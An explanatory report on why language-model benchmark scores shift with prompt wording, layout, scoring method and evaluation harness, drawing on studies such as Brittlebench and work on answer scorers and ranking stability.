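# Brittle Benchmark Scores: What They Show About a Test, and Whether to Narrow Deployment or Retrain the Model

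## What is a brittle benchmark score, and what is in dispute?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare artificial intelligence systems. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the score is usually the percentage of questions answered correctly. Developers advertise these scores, and companies consult them when choosing a model. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), people also increasingly rely on them for assurances about safety. A score is brittle when results change with details of the prompt that should make no difference, such as a colon, the labels on the answer options or a synonym in the instructions. The change can be in the score itself, the model's rank among other models, or which questions the model gets right.

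### From one question to a ranking

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of general knowledge with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, illustrates how a benchmark score is produced. Each question is called an item. One item is about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer, option A of four, is that the crisis damaged support for the American economic model. Before a model can answer an item, a program has to turn it into a string of text, called the prompt. The small decisions this requires about layout and wording make up the prompt format.

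Different groups make those decisions differently. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and publishes a ranking of them, investigated why its MMLU scores disagreed with published ones. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how three widely used programs presented this same item. Two of them, the original MMLU code and the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, differed as follows.

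| Part of the prompt | Original MMLU code | EleutherAI Harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | Announcement of multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy | None |
| Before the question | Nothing | "Question:" |
| Before the options | Nothing | "Choices:" |
| Options | Same text, lettered A to D | Same text, lettered A to D |
| Last line | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |

Nothing in the table is relevant to the financial crisis, and a person taking the test would hardly notice the difference. Researchers call a change like this a perturbation when they make it on purpose to see whether it affects the score.

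The model then processes the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far, and writes its answer one token at a time. A scorer (a rule, a program or a second model) marks the answer correct or incorrect. The evaluator calculates each model's accuracy, which is the share of items marked correct, and ranks the models by accuracy.

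### Three kinds of scorer

Marking answers is hard because a correct answer can take many forms. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Evaluators commonly deal with this problem in three ways.

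**Comparing the probabilities of the options.** The evaluator does not let the model write anything. A program computes how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. For a prompt $x$ and an option $y$ made up of tokens $y_0, \dots, y_{m-1}$, the quantity is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

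The program may compare the probabilities of only the letters A to D, or of the full text of the options. With full text, each extra token lowers an option's total probability. An option of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.25, while an option of four tokens with probability 0.6 each has about 0.13, so the program picks the shorter one. If it instead divides the logarithm of each total by the option's number of tokens, it picks the longer one.

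This scorer suits models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text but not yet to reply to questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the more common choice for such models, and *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) still applies it to partly trained ones. Its weakness is that it always returns an answer, even when the model was very unlikely to give one. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents an extreme case. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice item, then asked the model Qwen3-4B to forecast how many readers in a hundred would get it right, choosing from five numbers. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable next token was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted item first. The five numbers together had a median probability of about $10^{-15}$,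 but the scorer could still produce a forecast from them.

**Extracting the answer by rule.** The model writes freely, and a program searches the text for the answer, such as a single capital letter, and compares it with the answer key. Rules like this are by far the most common scoring method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. A rule takes little compute and scores the same response the same way every time, but a model that writes out the text of the right option without its letter may get no credit.

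**A judging model** is a second language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the response means the same as the correct answer. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used one. A judging model can handle unexpected phrasing, but it also makes errors. Some evaluators combine the methods. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, looks for an answer letter by rule and uses a judging model only when the rule finds none.

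### Measuring the movement

An evaluator who runs one benchmark in several formats gets several accuracies for each model. The standard deviation measures how far they typically lie from their average. Suppose one model scores 68, 70, 70 and 72 percent in four formats, and another scores 50, 60, 80 and 90 percent. Both average 70 percent, but the standard deviation is 1.4 points for the first model and 15.8 points for the second. Some researchers prefer the spread, the best score minus the worst, which is 4 points for the first model and 40 for the second.

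Rankings are usually compared with a different measure, Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 when the models rank in the same order under two formats, and −1 when the order is reversed. An example with four models uses scores that Hugging Face published. HELM is Stanford University's evaluation program, and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | HELM score | Rank | Harness score | Rank | $d^2$ |
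|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 1 | 0.488 | 2 | 1 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 2 | 0.457 | 3 | 1 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 3 | 0.527 | 1 | 4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.471 | 4 | 0.377 | 4 | 0 |

With $K$ models the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{K(K^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{4 \times 15} = 0.4.$$

Falcon-40B's move from third place to first was enough to lower the correlation to 0.4, which is a reason to be cautious about figures based on only a few models. The example also doesn't show whether the prompts or the scoring caused the change in ranking, because HELM and the Harness differed in both. HELM checked whether the model would write the right letter, while the Harness compared the probabilities of the full answer options.

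The standard deviation and the rank correlation can disagree. A format that lowers every model's score by ten points produces a large standard deviation but doesn't change the ranking. When models score within a point of each other, a tiny shift can reorder them. Both measures can also miss changes in which items a model answers correctly. A model may answer 70 out of 100 items correctly under each of two formats, but 20 of the 70 may be different items.

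### Construct, reliability and validity

An MMLU score is supposed to represent something more general than performance on the benchmark's 14,042 questions, such as knowledge or reasoning. Social scientists call the ability or trait behind a score a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. For GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, Bean and colleagues identify the construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task as answering grade-school word problems, and the scorer as exact match.

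Reliability is how far a score or ranking would repeat if someone ran the test again under other acceptable conditions. Validity is how far the evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of the score. Shepard (2016) takes this definition of validity from the standards of the American educational and psychological testing associations, and stresses that interpretation and use belong together in it. A test is therefore not valid or invalid in itself. For example, a candidate who takes the written theory test for a driving license twice in a week will probably get much the same mark, so the test is reliable. The mark is good evidence that the candidate knows the rules of the road, but it is not a valid measure of driving skill, since someone who has never driven can pass.

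Brittleness is primarily a failure of reliability. It is also a validity problem when the format causes score differences that readers attribute to the construct, for instance when one model beats another at "reasoning" because it handles lettered lists better. Such differences are called construct-irrelevant variance. Few benchmarks include the means to detect it. Only 16.0% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

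### How the issue arose

Evaluators had shared anecdotes about odd formatting effects for some time before anyone measured them on a large scale. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only separators, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and recorded the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B was 76. In one task, sorting short passages into four types of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. Random guessing among four labels would average 25 percent, so the lower score suggests a systematic bias toward wrong labels.

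The same study found that comparisons between models were unreliable. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14 percent of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76 percent of those reversals, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain most of them.

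In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ran eleven models on MMLU and changed the order of the answer options, the symbols that label them or the scoring method. Models moved by up to eight places in the ranking. Llama-2-7B scored 41.8 percent on the ordinary test, 66.4 percent when the right answer was always option A, and 23.4 percent when it was always D. Removing the subject from the instructions or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" left the ranking almost unchanged. The team tried to separate the sources of the effect but could not establish how much each contributed.

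In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied how wording affects scores by testing 20 models on 39 tasks with large sets of instruction paraphrases, which were written by machine and checked by hand. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the score of one version of Google's Flan-T5 model by an average of 28 points and raised that of a larger version by 46. Some of this variation is noise, because each paraphrase ran on only 100 items, and at an accuracy near 50 percent a sample of that size has a standard error of about five points. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because the differences between instructions were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases.

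The models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier, and later sections give newer results. The studies also relied heavily on option probabilities and strict matching, and the choice between them affected how sensitive scores were to formatting. Sclar and colleagues found that 24 percent of single formatting changes moved accuracy by five points or more when a program matched the start of the written answer, while 11 percent did when it compared probabilities.

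### Two questions

A score may move because the scorer rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar form. Chance also plays a part whenever the set of items is small or the model's words are sampled partly at random. The benchmark may require something besides the construct, such as skill with lettered lists, or the model may lack a stable ability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the reported sensitivity to scoring, which this report calls the artifact reading. On the validity-failure reading, brittleness shows that nobody has yet established that the benchmark measures the intended ability. The two readings are partly compatible, because a benchmark can have both a poor scorer and a doubtful construct.

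What to do about a brittle result is a separate question. Evaluators can repair the test with a better scorer, more formats or new items. They can also limit their claims about the model, or its use, to conditions that the evidence covers. Or developers can retrain the model, changing its weights (the numerical values it acquired in training) to make it steadier. Sclar and colleagues considered versions of all three in 2023. They recommended reporting a range of scores, accepted that someone building a product may settle on one format that works, and left training for robustness to future research.

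The right remedy depends on how the model will be used as well as on what makes its score brittle. A tendency to favor option A in multiple-choice questions is a property of the model, but it matters little to a company whose customers never see lettered options, and an evaluator can offset it by shuffling the answers. A scorer so strict that it rejects correct replies is a fault in the test, but if the company's own software applies an equally strict rule, its customers will lose the same correct answers.

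## How far do scores and rankings move when only the wording or layout changes?

The early studies of brittleness tested models from 2023 or before, which left open whether larger and better-trained models would be steadier. The broadest recent test is Meta's *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, revised October 2026). It made 15 kinds of change to existing benchmarks and tested eight models on the altered versions. Two are commercial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The other six are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Meta's own Llama models.

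### What Brittlebench changes

In six of the 15 changes, a program alters words or spacing. It adds typos, deletes common words such as "of" and "to", merges neighboring words, splits words in two, puts spaces around punctuation, or inserts runs of spaces throughout the text. Three changes pad the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. Three add a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase. For the last three, GPT-4o rewrote each question with new vocabulary, with new syntax or without restrictions.

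Padding and rewording resemble choices a benchmark's designer might make, but the typos are harsher. By default the program gives every word an even chance of a typo, far more than most people make, so the result shows how a model performs on badly damaged text.

The team accepted a change if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions from the four riskiest types (typos, deletions, merges and splits) and found five that failed. Some failures involved phrases such as "greater than", where damaging a word changes the question's logic. Three human experts labeled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the answers stayed the same, though an altered question can still be harder to read.

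### How many points the models lost

Most of the results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. The models could reason in writing before marking a final answer letter, which a program then extracted. For six of the eight models, the table gives the percentage-point loss in average accuracy from the most harmful change in each group.

| Model | Words and spacing | Padding | Added text | Rewording |
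|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Runs of extra spaces lowered Claude's accuracy the most, from 78.64 to 72.15 percent. Typos lowered GPT-5's the most, from 73.97 to 64.65 percent. The average loss over all six changes to words and spacing was smaller, about 3.2 points for Claude and about 5.5 for GPT-5. The losses also depend on the benchmarks. When the team resampled the six benchmarks, the 95 percent interval for the worst-case loss ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

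The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many evaluators do to save computation, so its losses here are little evidence of how it would behave with more time to reason. On the unchanged benchmarks, it scored below Qwen3-4B, the smallest Qwen in the study, which averaged 75.71 percent.

Padding the prompt produced larger differences between the models. Adding five quotation marks at each end cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.48 to 21.87 percent. The same marks lowered Claude's accuracy by less than two points, and spaces or line breaks raised it slightly. Having GPT-4o reword the questions made little difference to any model except GPT-5. Mizrahi and colleagues seem to have found a larger effect, but they paraphrased the instructions, not the questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may also have made some questions easier by standardizing their language.

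The changes can lower scores far more when the model has to write more than a single-letter answer. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B from 37.2 to 0.9 percent and Llama-3.3-70B from 47.6 to 1.8 percent. The models copied the damaged words into their programs, and a program won't run if a variable name has a space in the middle. The intended logic was often intact, but a programmer would still have received broken code. The models did fail to clean up the input, but that is little evidence of how well they can program.

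### Why a single character can matter

Many benchmarks put a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separated the examples. They tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign. The results on MMLU, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread | Standard deviation |
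|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.99 | 33.68 | 18.31 | 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.02 | 41.53 | 23.49 | 5.72 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.16 | 30.79 | 29.37 | 5.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.23 | 64.18 | 16.05 | 4.08 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59 | 32.97 | 45.63 | 8.80 |

The typical effect is smaller than the spread. GPT-4o averaged 69.3 percent, and its worst score, with a question mark as the separator, was more than four standard deviations lower. The effect also varies by benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four open models had spreads of only 1.8 to 10.5 points. The team also deliberately used a simple set-up that was not tuned to maximize any model's score. Even so, a standard deviation of four points is larger than the gap between some neighboring models in Brittlebench.

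Part of this movement arises inside the model, before a scorer sees any answer. Su and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt that listed keys with their values, then asked for the value of one key. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the separator. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, was 25 percent higher on the correct key with a line break than with a space. Adding one line that told the model which character separated the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score from 49.7 to 63.9 percent.

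The way a program splits text into tokens partly explains why scores change with the format of lettered options. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) studied visual question answering, where the model sees an image and picks an answer to a question about it. They created 48 formats by combining four sets of labels (such as A to D or 1 to 4), four ways of punctuating a label and three ways of separating the options. They tested seven models on five datasets in every format. They also rotated the options through the positions, so a preference for the first or last option cannot explain the results.

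A person would treat "(A)" and "A." as the same label, but some tokenizers fuse the opening bracket and letter of "(A)" into one token. The letter A then never appears in the input as its own token, although the model has to produce it as the answer. Four of the seven models did worse in formats with fused labels, by an average of 5 points for Phi-3.5 and 43 for LLaVA-1.5. Two others, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL, still performed well. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma-3 never fused a label, and its scores varied least of the seven.

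Layout also matters when the scorer runs the model's answer as code instead of looking for a letter. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, tested ten open models on eight programming tasks, most of them scored this way. They wrote 100 versions of each task's prompt, using GPT-4o to make small edits and checking them by hand. Changing "Your test method should begin with" to "Initiate your test method with" lowered CodeLlama-13B's score from 78 to 46 percent on one task and raised Mistral-7B's from 50 to 55.

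One of Pan and colleagues' headline figures is weaker than it looks. In 24 percent of the combinations of model and task, the original prompt's score lay more than one standard deviation from the average of the 100 versions, which they call a substantial variation. But if the original prompt were a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution, about 32 percent of cases would lie that far out. The measure shows whether the original prompt was typical, but not how many points the score can change by. A more informative result is that the best version beat the original by more than a tenth of the original's score in 39 percent of the combinations. Some of that gain is luck, since the best of 100 attempts usually benefits from chance.

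### When the ranking changes

In Brittlebench, the changes lowered some models' scores more than others', so rankings moved too. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases, where a case is one kind of change on one benchmark. This figure does not cover Claude or GPT-5.

It also counts any change in the order, however slight. If two neighbors among six models swap places, Spearman's rank correlation with the original order is still 0.94. Without solved examples in the prompt, most wording and layout changes gave average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, which corresponds to a few such swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order more, with averages of 0.67 and 0.63. Several models already had similar scores on the unchanged benchmarks. The three Qwen models averaged 81.5, 78.5 and 75.7 percent, and two of the Llama models were less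 than two points apart.

Some reversals involved larger gaps. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-32B led Llama-3.3-70B by 65 percent to 54. Padding lowered Qwen to 20 percent but Llama only to 49. In the separator study, choosing the right character could put any of the small models first on MMLU. In the visual study, LLaVA-OV ranked second from last on one dataset when the options were labeled with lowercase letters in double brackets, and first when they were labeled with capital letters with dots. Its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between the two formats.

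The code study found more agreement. Pan and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under all 100 prompts and 0 if the rankings show no agreement. For the ten models, W was between 0.83 and 0.94 on seven of the eight tasks. It was 0.30 on the other task, in which models judge whether a piece of code contains a defect. The scores the team quotes for that task are between 42 and 58 percent, close to what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question, so the models may have differed little in ability. Agreement was often lower among related models. For three sizes of CodeLlama, W fell to 0.61 on one test-writing task and 0.49 on another, which means the smaller versions sometimes beat the larger ones.

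The best prompt for one model may not be the best for another. When Pan and colleagues compared the ten best prompts for each pair of models, the two lists shared about one or two prompts. Two lists of ten drawn at random from a hundred would share one on average. A benchmark with a single fixed prompt will therefore favor some models over others, usually unintentionally.

### Items that change while accuracy stays the same

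To capture changes in which items a model gets right, Romanou and colleagues record whether the model answers each item correctly under each version of the prompt. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to item $i$ under prompt $j$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\bar{Y}_i$ be the share of prompts under which the model gets item $i$ right. The variance of all these ones and zeros splits into two parts:

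$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(\bar{Y}_i)}_{\text{item variance}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{\text{prompt variance}}$$

Item variance is large when the model reliably gets some items right and others wrong. Prompt variance is large when the same item goes from right to wrong as the prompt changes. The brittleness score is the prompt variance divided by the total variance.

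A constructed example with four items and four prompts shows how the formula works.

| Item | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Item average | Variance across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Accuracy** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** | | |

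The model gets two items right under every prompt, so the spread and the standard deviation of its accuracy are both zero. The item averages are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and their overall mean is 0.5. The two parts of the variance are

$$V_{\text{item}} = \frac{0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.125, \qquad V_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25}{4} = 0.125.$$

The total variation in correctness is 0.25, and the brittleness score is 0.5, meaning that half of that variation comes from the prompt. The accuracy figures don't show this, but it matters to anyone who needs an answer to item C in particular.

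In Brittlebench, prompt variance made up roughly half of the total variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Half is a large share. For example, a model that averages 80 percent has a total variance of 0.16. Prompt variance would make up half of that if the model got 32 percent of the items right under only half of the prompts and its results on the other items never changed.

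These shares are upper bounds on the effect of the prompt, because the team ran each version only once. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of items C and D right on any run, whatever the prompt. A single run under each of the four prompts could produce the table above, and the formula would count that random variation as brittleness. Repeated runs of the same prompt would show how much of the variation is random. The team ran Claude at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model choose its most probable token each time, which should reduce random variation but not eliminate it. The score also depends on which changes the evaluator includes, since harsher ones raise it, and it misses cases in which a model moves from one wrong answer to another.

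Prompt variance accounted for over half of the total on MMLU and GPQA, while item variance dominated on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation. They argue that many models now have similar knowledge of the material, so they differ mainly in how steady they are when the format changes. That may be right, but the score does not test it, because it adds up variance within each model and does not compare models with each other.

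### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models were not consistently steadier. The worst loss from padding was 7.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 16.5 for the 8-billion one and 5.4 for the 32-billion one. In the separator study, Llama-3.1-70B was slightly steadier than Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU but less steady on a test of common sense, where its scores varied by 40 points, compared with 29 for the smaller model.

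Rosenthal and colleagues also tested larger models and two commercial ones on V*Bench, one of their five visual datasets. Across the 48 formats, GPT-5.2 nano scored between 57.2 and 61.4 percent and GPT-5.2 mini between 67.6 and 71.8. Each model's score varied by about four points, much less than the gap between them, so mini beat nano in every format. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL beat the 7-billion-parameter version in 41 formats and lost in the other seven.

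Having the model reason step by step before answering also helped only a little. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with the three most damaging word-level changes. The changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning (from 92.00 to 89.21 percent) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02 to 90.64 percent). The difference of 0.41 points is statistically significant but removes only about 15 percent of the loss. The changes also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as judged by GPT-5, which may be why the reasoning did not help more.

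Both drops are well below the 5.1 points that Claude lost on average under the same three changes in the main results. This analysis excluded questions for which the scoring program could not extract an answer, so extraction failures may account for part of the difference.

The newest models in these four studies are GPT-5.2 mini and nano. None tested a model released since mid-2026, so their figures do not measure how much a system such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra depends on layout.

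### Format and set-up

Published scores for the same model often differ for reasons well beyond wording and layout. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an article by Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, separates several of these reasons. It first compares how four software libraries present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The libraries differ in their instructions, the punctuation of the options, and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. One uses a temperature of 0, two use 0.5, and one uses 1.

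Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74 to 80 percent. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much. Variation of this size is expected, because a test of 198 questions has a standard error of about three points at 77 percent accuracy. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributed the same range to configuration without mentioning that the differences were not significant. Epoch AI concluded that the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks like this one. Brittlebench does not directly contradict that conclusion, since its harshest changes damage the question and it ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

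Epoch AI found larger differences when it looked beyond the prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, a model fixes real software bugs through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. Switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The company hosting the model can matter even more. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80 percent on GPQA-Diamond with some hosts and below 40 with others. Some hosts had cut answers short or refused requests when traffic was heavy, and Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers. A gap like this comes from faults in the service, so it doesn't measure the model's sensitivity to prompts.

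Removing the answer options also changes more than the format. When Rosenthal and colleagues had models write their own answers, the resulting ranking was almost unrelated to the multiple-choice ranking on one dataset and agreed moderately with it on two others.

The most striking recent gap is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a model in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) points out that the model reached that score only with an adapted set-up. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3 percent, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November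 2026).

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 about an earlier version, explains that under the standard set-up a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard set-up and 99.9 percent under the adapted one. Playing a game from memory is a different task from playing it from brief notes, so the gap is not brittleness in the sense of this report.

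The model and the harness both contributed to Astra's higher score, though Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with similar features that retained its reasoning and condensed its context. Sol's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but Astra later scored far higher with comparable help.

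The same features determined which company was ahead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent, well above Sol's official result but below Sol's result with the extra features. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that a set-up built for the benchmark is unacceptable, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable if evaluators report them and the cost. On that view, a ranking compares models together with the software their developers supply, which is useful to a customer who will buy both.

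## How much of the movement comes from the way answers are scored?

A model can give the same answers under two prompt formats and get different scores if the scorer recognizes the answers in only one format. On the artifact reading, this explains most of the brittleness that researchers have reported. Hua and colleagues made the fullest case for that view in November 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. In their results, scoring caused some very large swings, but a good deal of movement remained with a better scorer.

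### A right answer that earns no credit

Suppose a question asks which part of a plant makes most of its food, and option B is "leaves". A model might write "B" under one format and "Leaves make most of a plant's food" under another. A scoring program that searches for a capital letter standing alone accepts the first answer but misses the second. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but writes 30 of those answers as full sentences, its score falls from 80 to 50 percent.

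A scorer can also read the wrong part of a response. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a program that took the last option a model mentioned as its answer, even though the prompt had asked for the answer on its own line. A model that answered and then explained why the other options were wrong could therefore be scored on an option it had rejected. Models that gave short replies were not affected. On one test, the fault gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points, which disappeared once the program read the requested line.

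Scoring programs often reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of the programs and models that mark answers during training. Many of these checkers work like benchmark scorers. In one audit cited in the survey, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The usual causes of these errors were differences in language, formatting or notation. In another audit, four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the right one.

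Comparing the probabilities of the option letters avoids misreading written answers, but it can fail when the model is about to write something else, as with Qwen3-4B's forecasts. One template that Hua and colleagues used asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option B". That reply begins with "I", so the letters' probabilities at the first word may be a poor guide to the option the model eventually chooses.

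### Replacing the scorer

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They ran each benchmark with twelve templates. Three benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, GPQA Diamond and OpenbookQA, another test of school science). For these, the templates varied the instructions, the requested reply format and the option labels, which were letters in eight templates and numbers in four. In the other three, the model wrote its own answers to questions about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics problems (MATH) or short factual questions (SimpleQA).

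The team first scored answers with conventional methods, using option probabilities for the multiple-choice benchmarks, word overlap with the correct answer for NarrativeQA, and a program that checks mathematical equivalence for MATH. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each written answer matched the answer key. SimpleQA has no standard rule-based scorer, so the team used only Gemini there.

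The largest change was on ARC-Challenge. When answers were scored by option probabilities, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the judge instead reduced the standard deviation to half a point. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Scores for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, also became steadier, and its average accuracy rose from 37 to 56 percent, which suggests that the conventional scoring method had marked wrong some questions the model could answer.

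Gemma-2's lowest score, 25 percent, is what guessing among four options would give. If the model had scored 25 percent on the four numbered templates and 90 on the eight lettered ones, the standard deviation would be 31 points, close to the 28 that the team reported. A scoring program that still compared letters when the prompt used numbers would produce this pattern. This explanation is a guess, because Hua and colleagues do not specify which labels the program compared, but it is more plausible than the model losing its knowledge of school science when the options are numbered.

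The team also checked the judge against people. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The team compared the students' majority verdict with the judge's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.92 over all six benchmarks combined and only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but it was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge, so the steadier scores on that benchmark, at least, are real.

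### What the tables support

The other multiple-choice benchmarks support a weaker conclusion. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates.

| Benchmark | Four open models, option probabilities | Same four models, judge | All seven models, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The judge improved agreement on all three, but on GPQA Diamond the four open models reached only 0.50. The figure of 0.90 includes the three commercial models, and adding models that are clearly stronger raises the correlation even if the order of the others is no steadier. With four models, a correlation of 0.50 means that the squared rank differences add up to 5. Suppose three stronger models join them and always take the top three places in the same order. Their rank differences are zero, so the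 sum stays at 5 while the number of models rises to seven:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 5}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.91.$$

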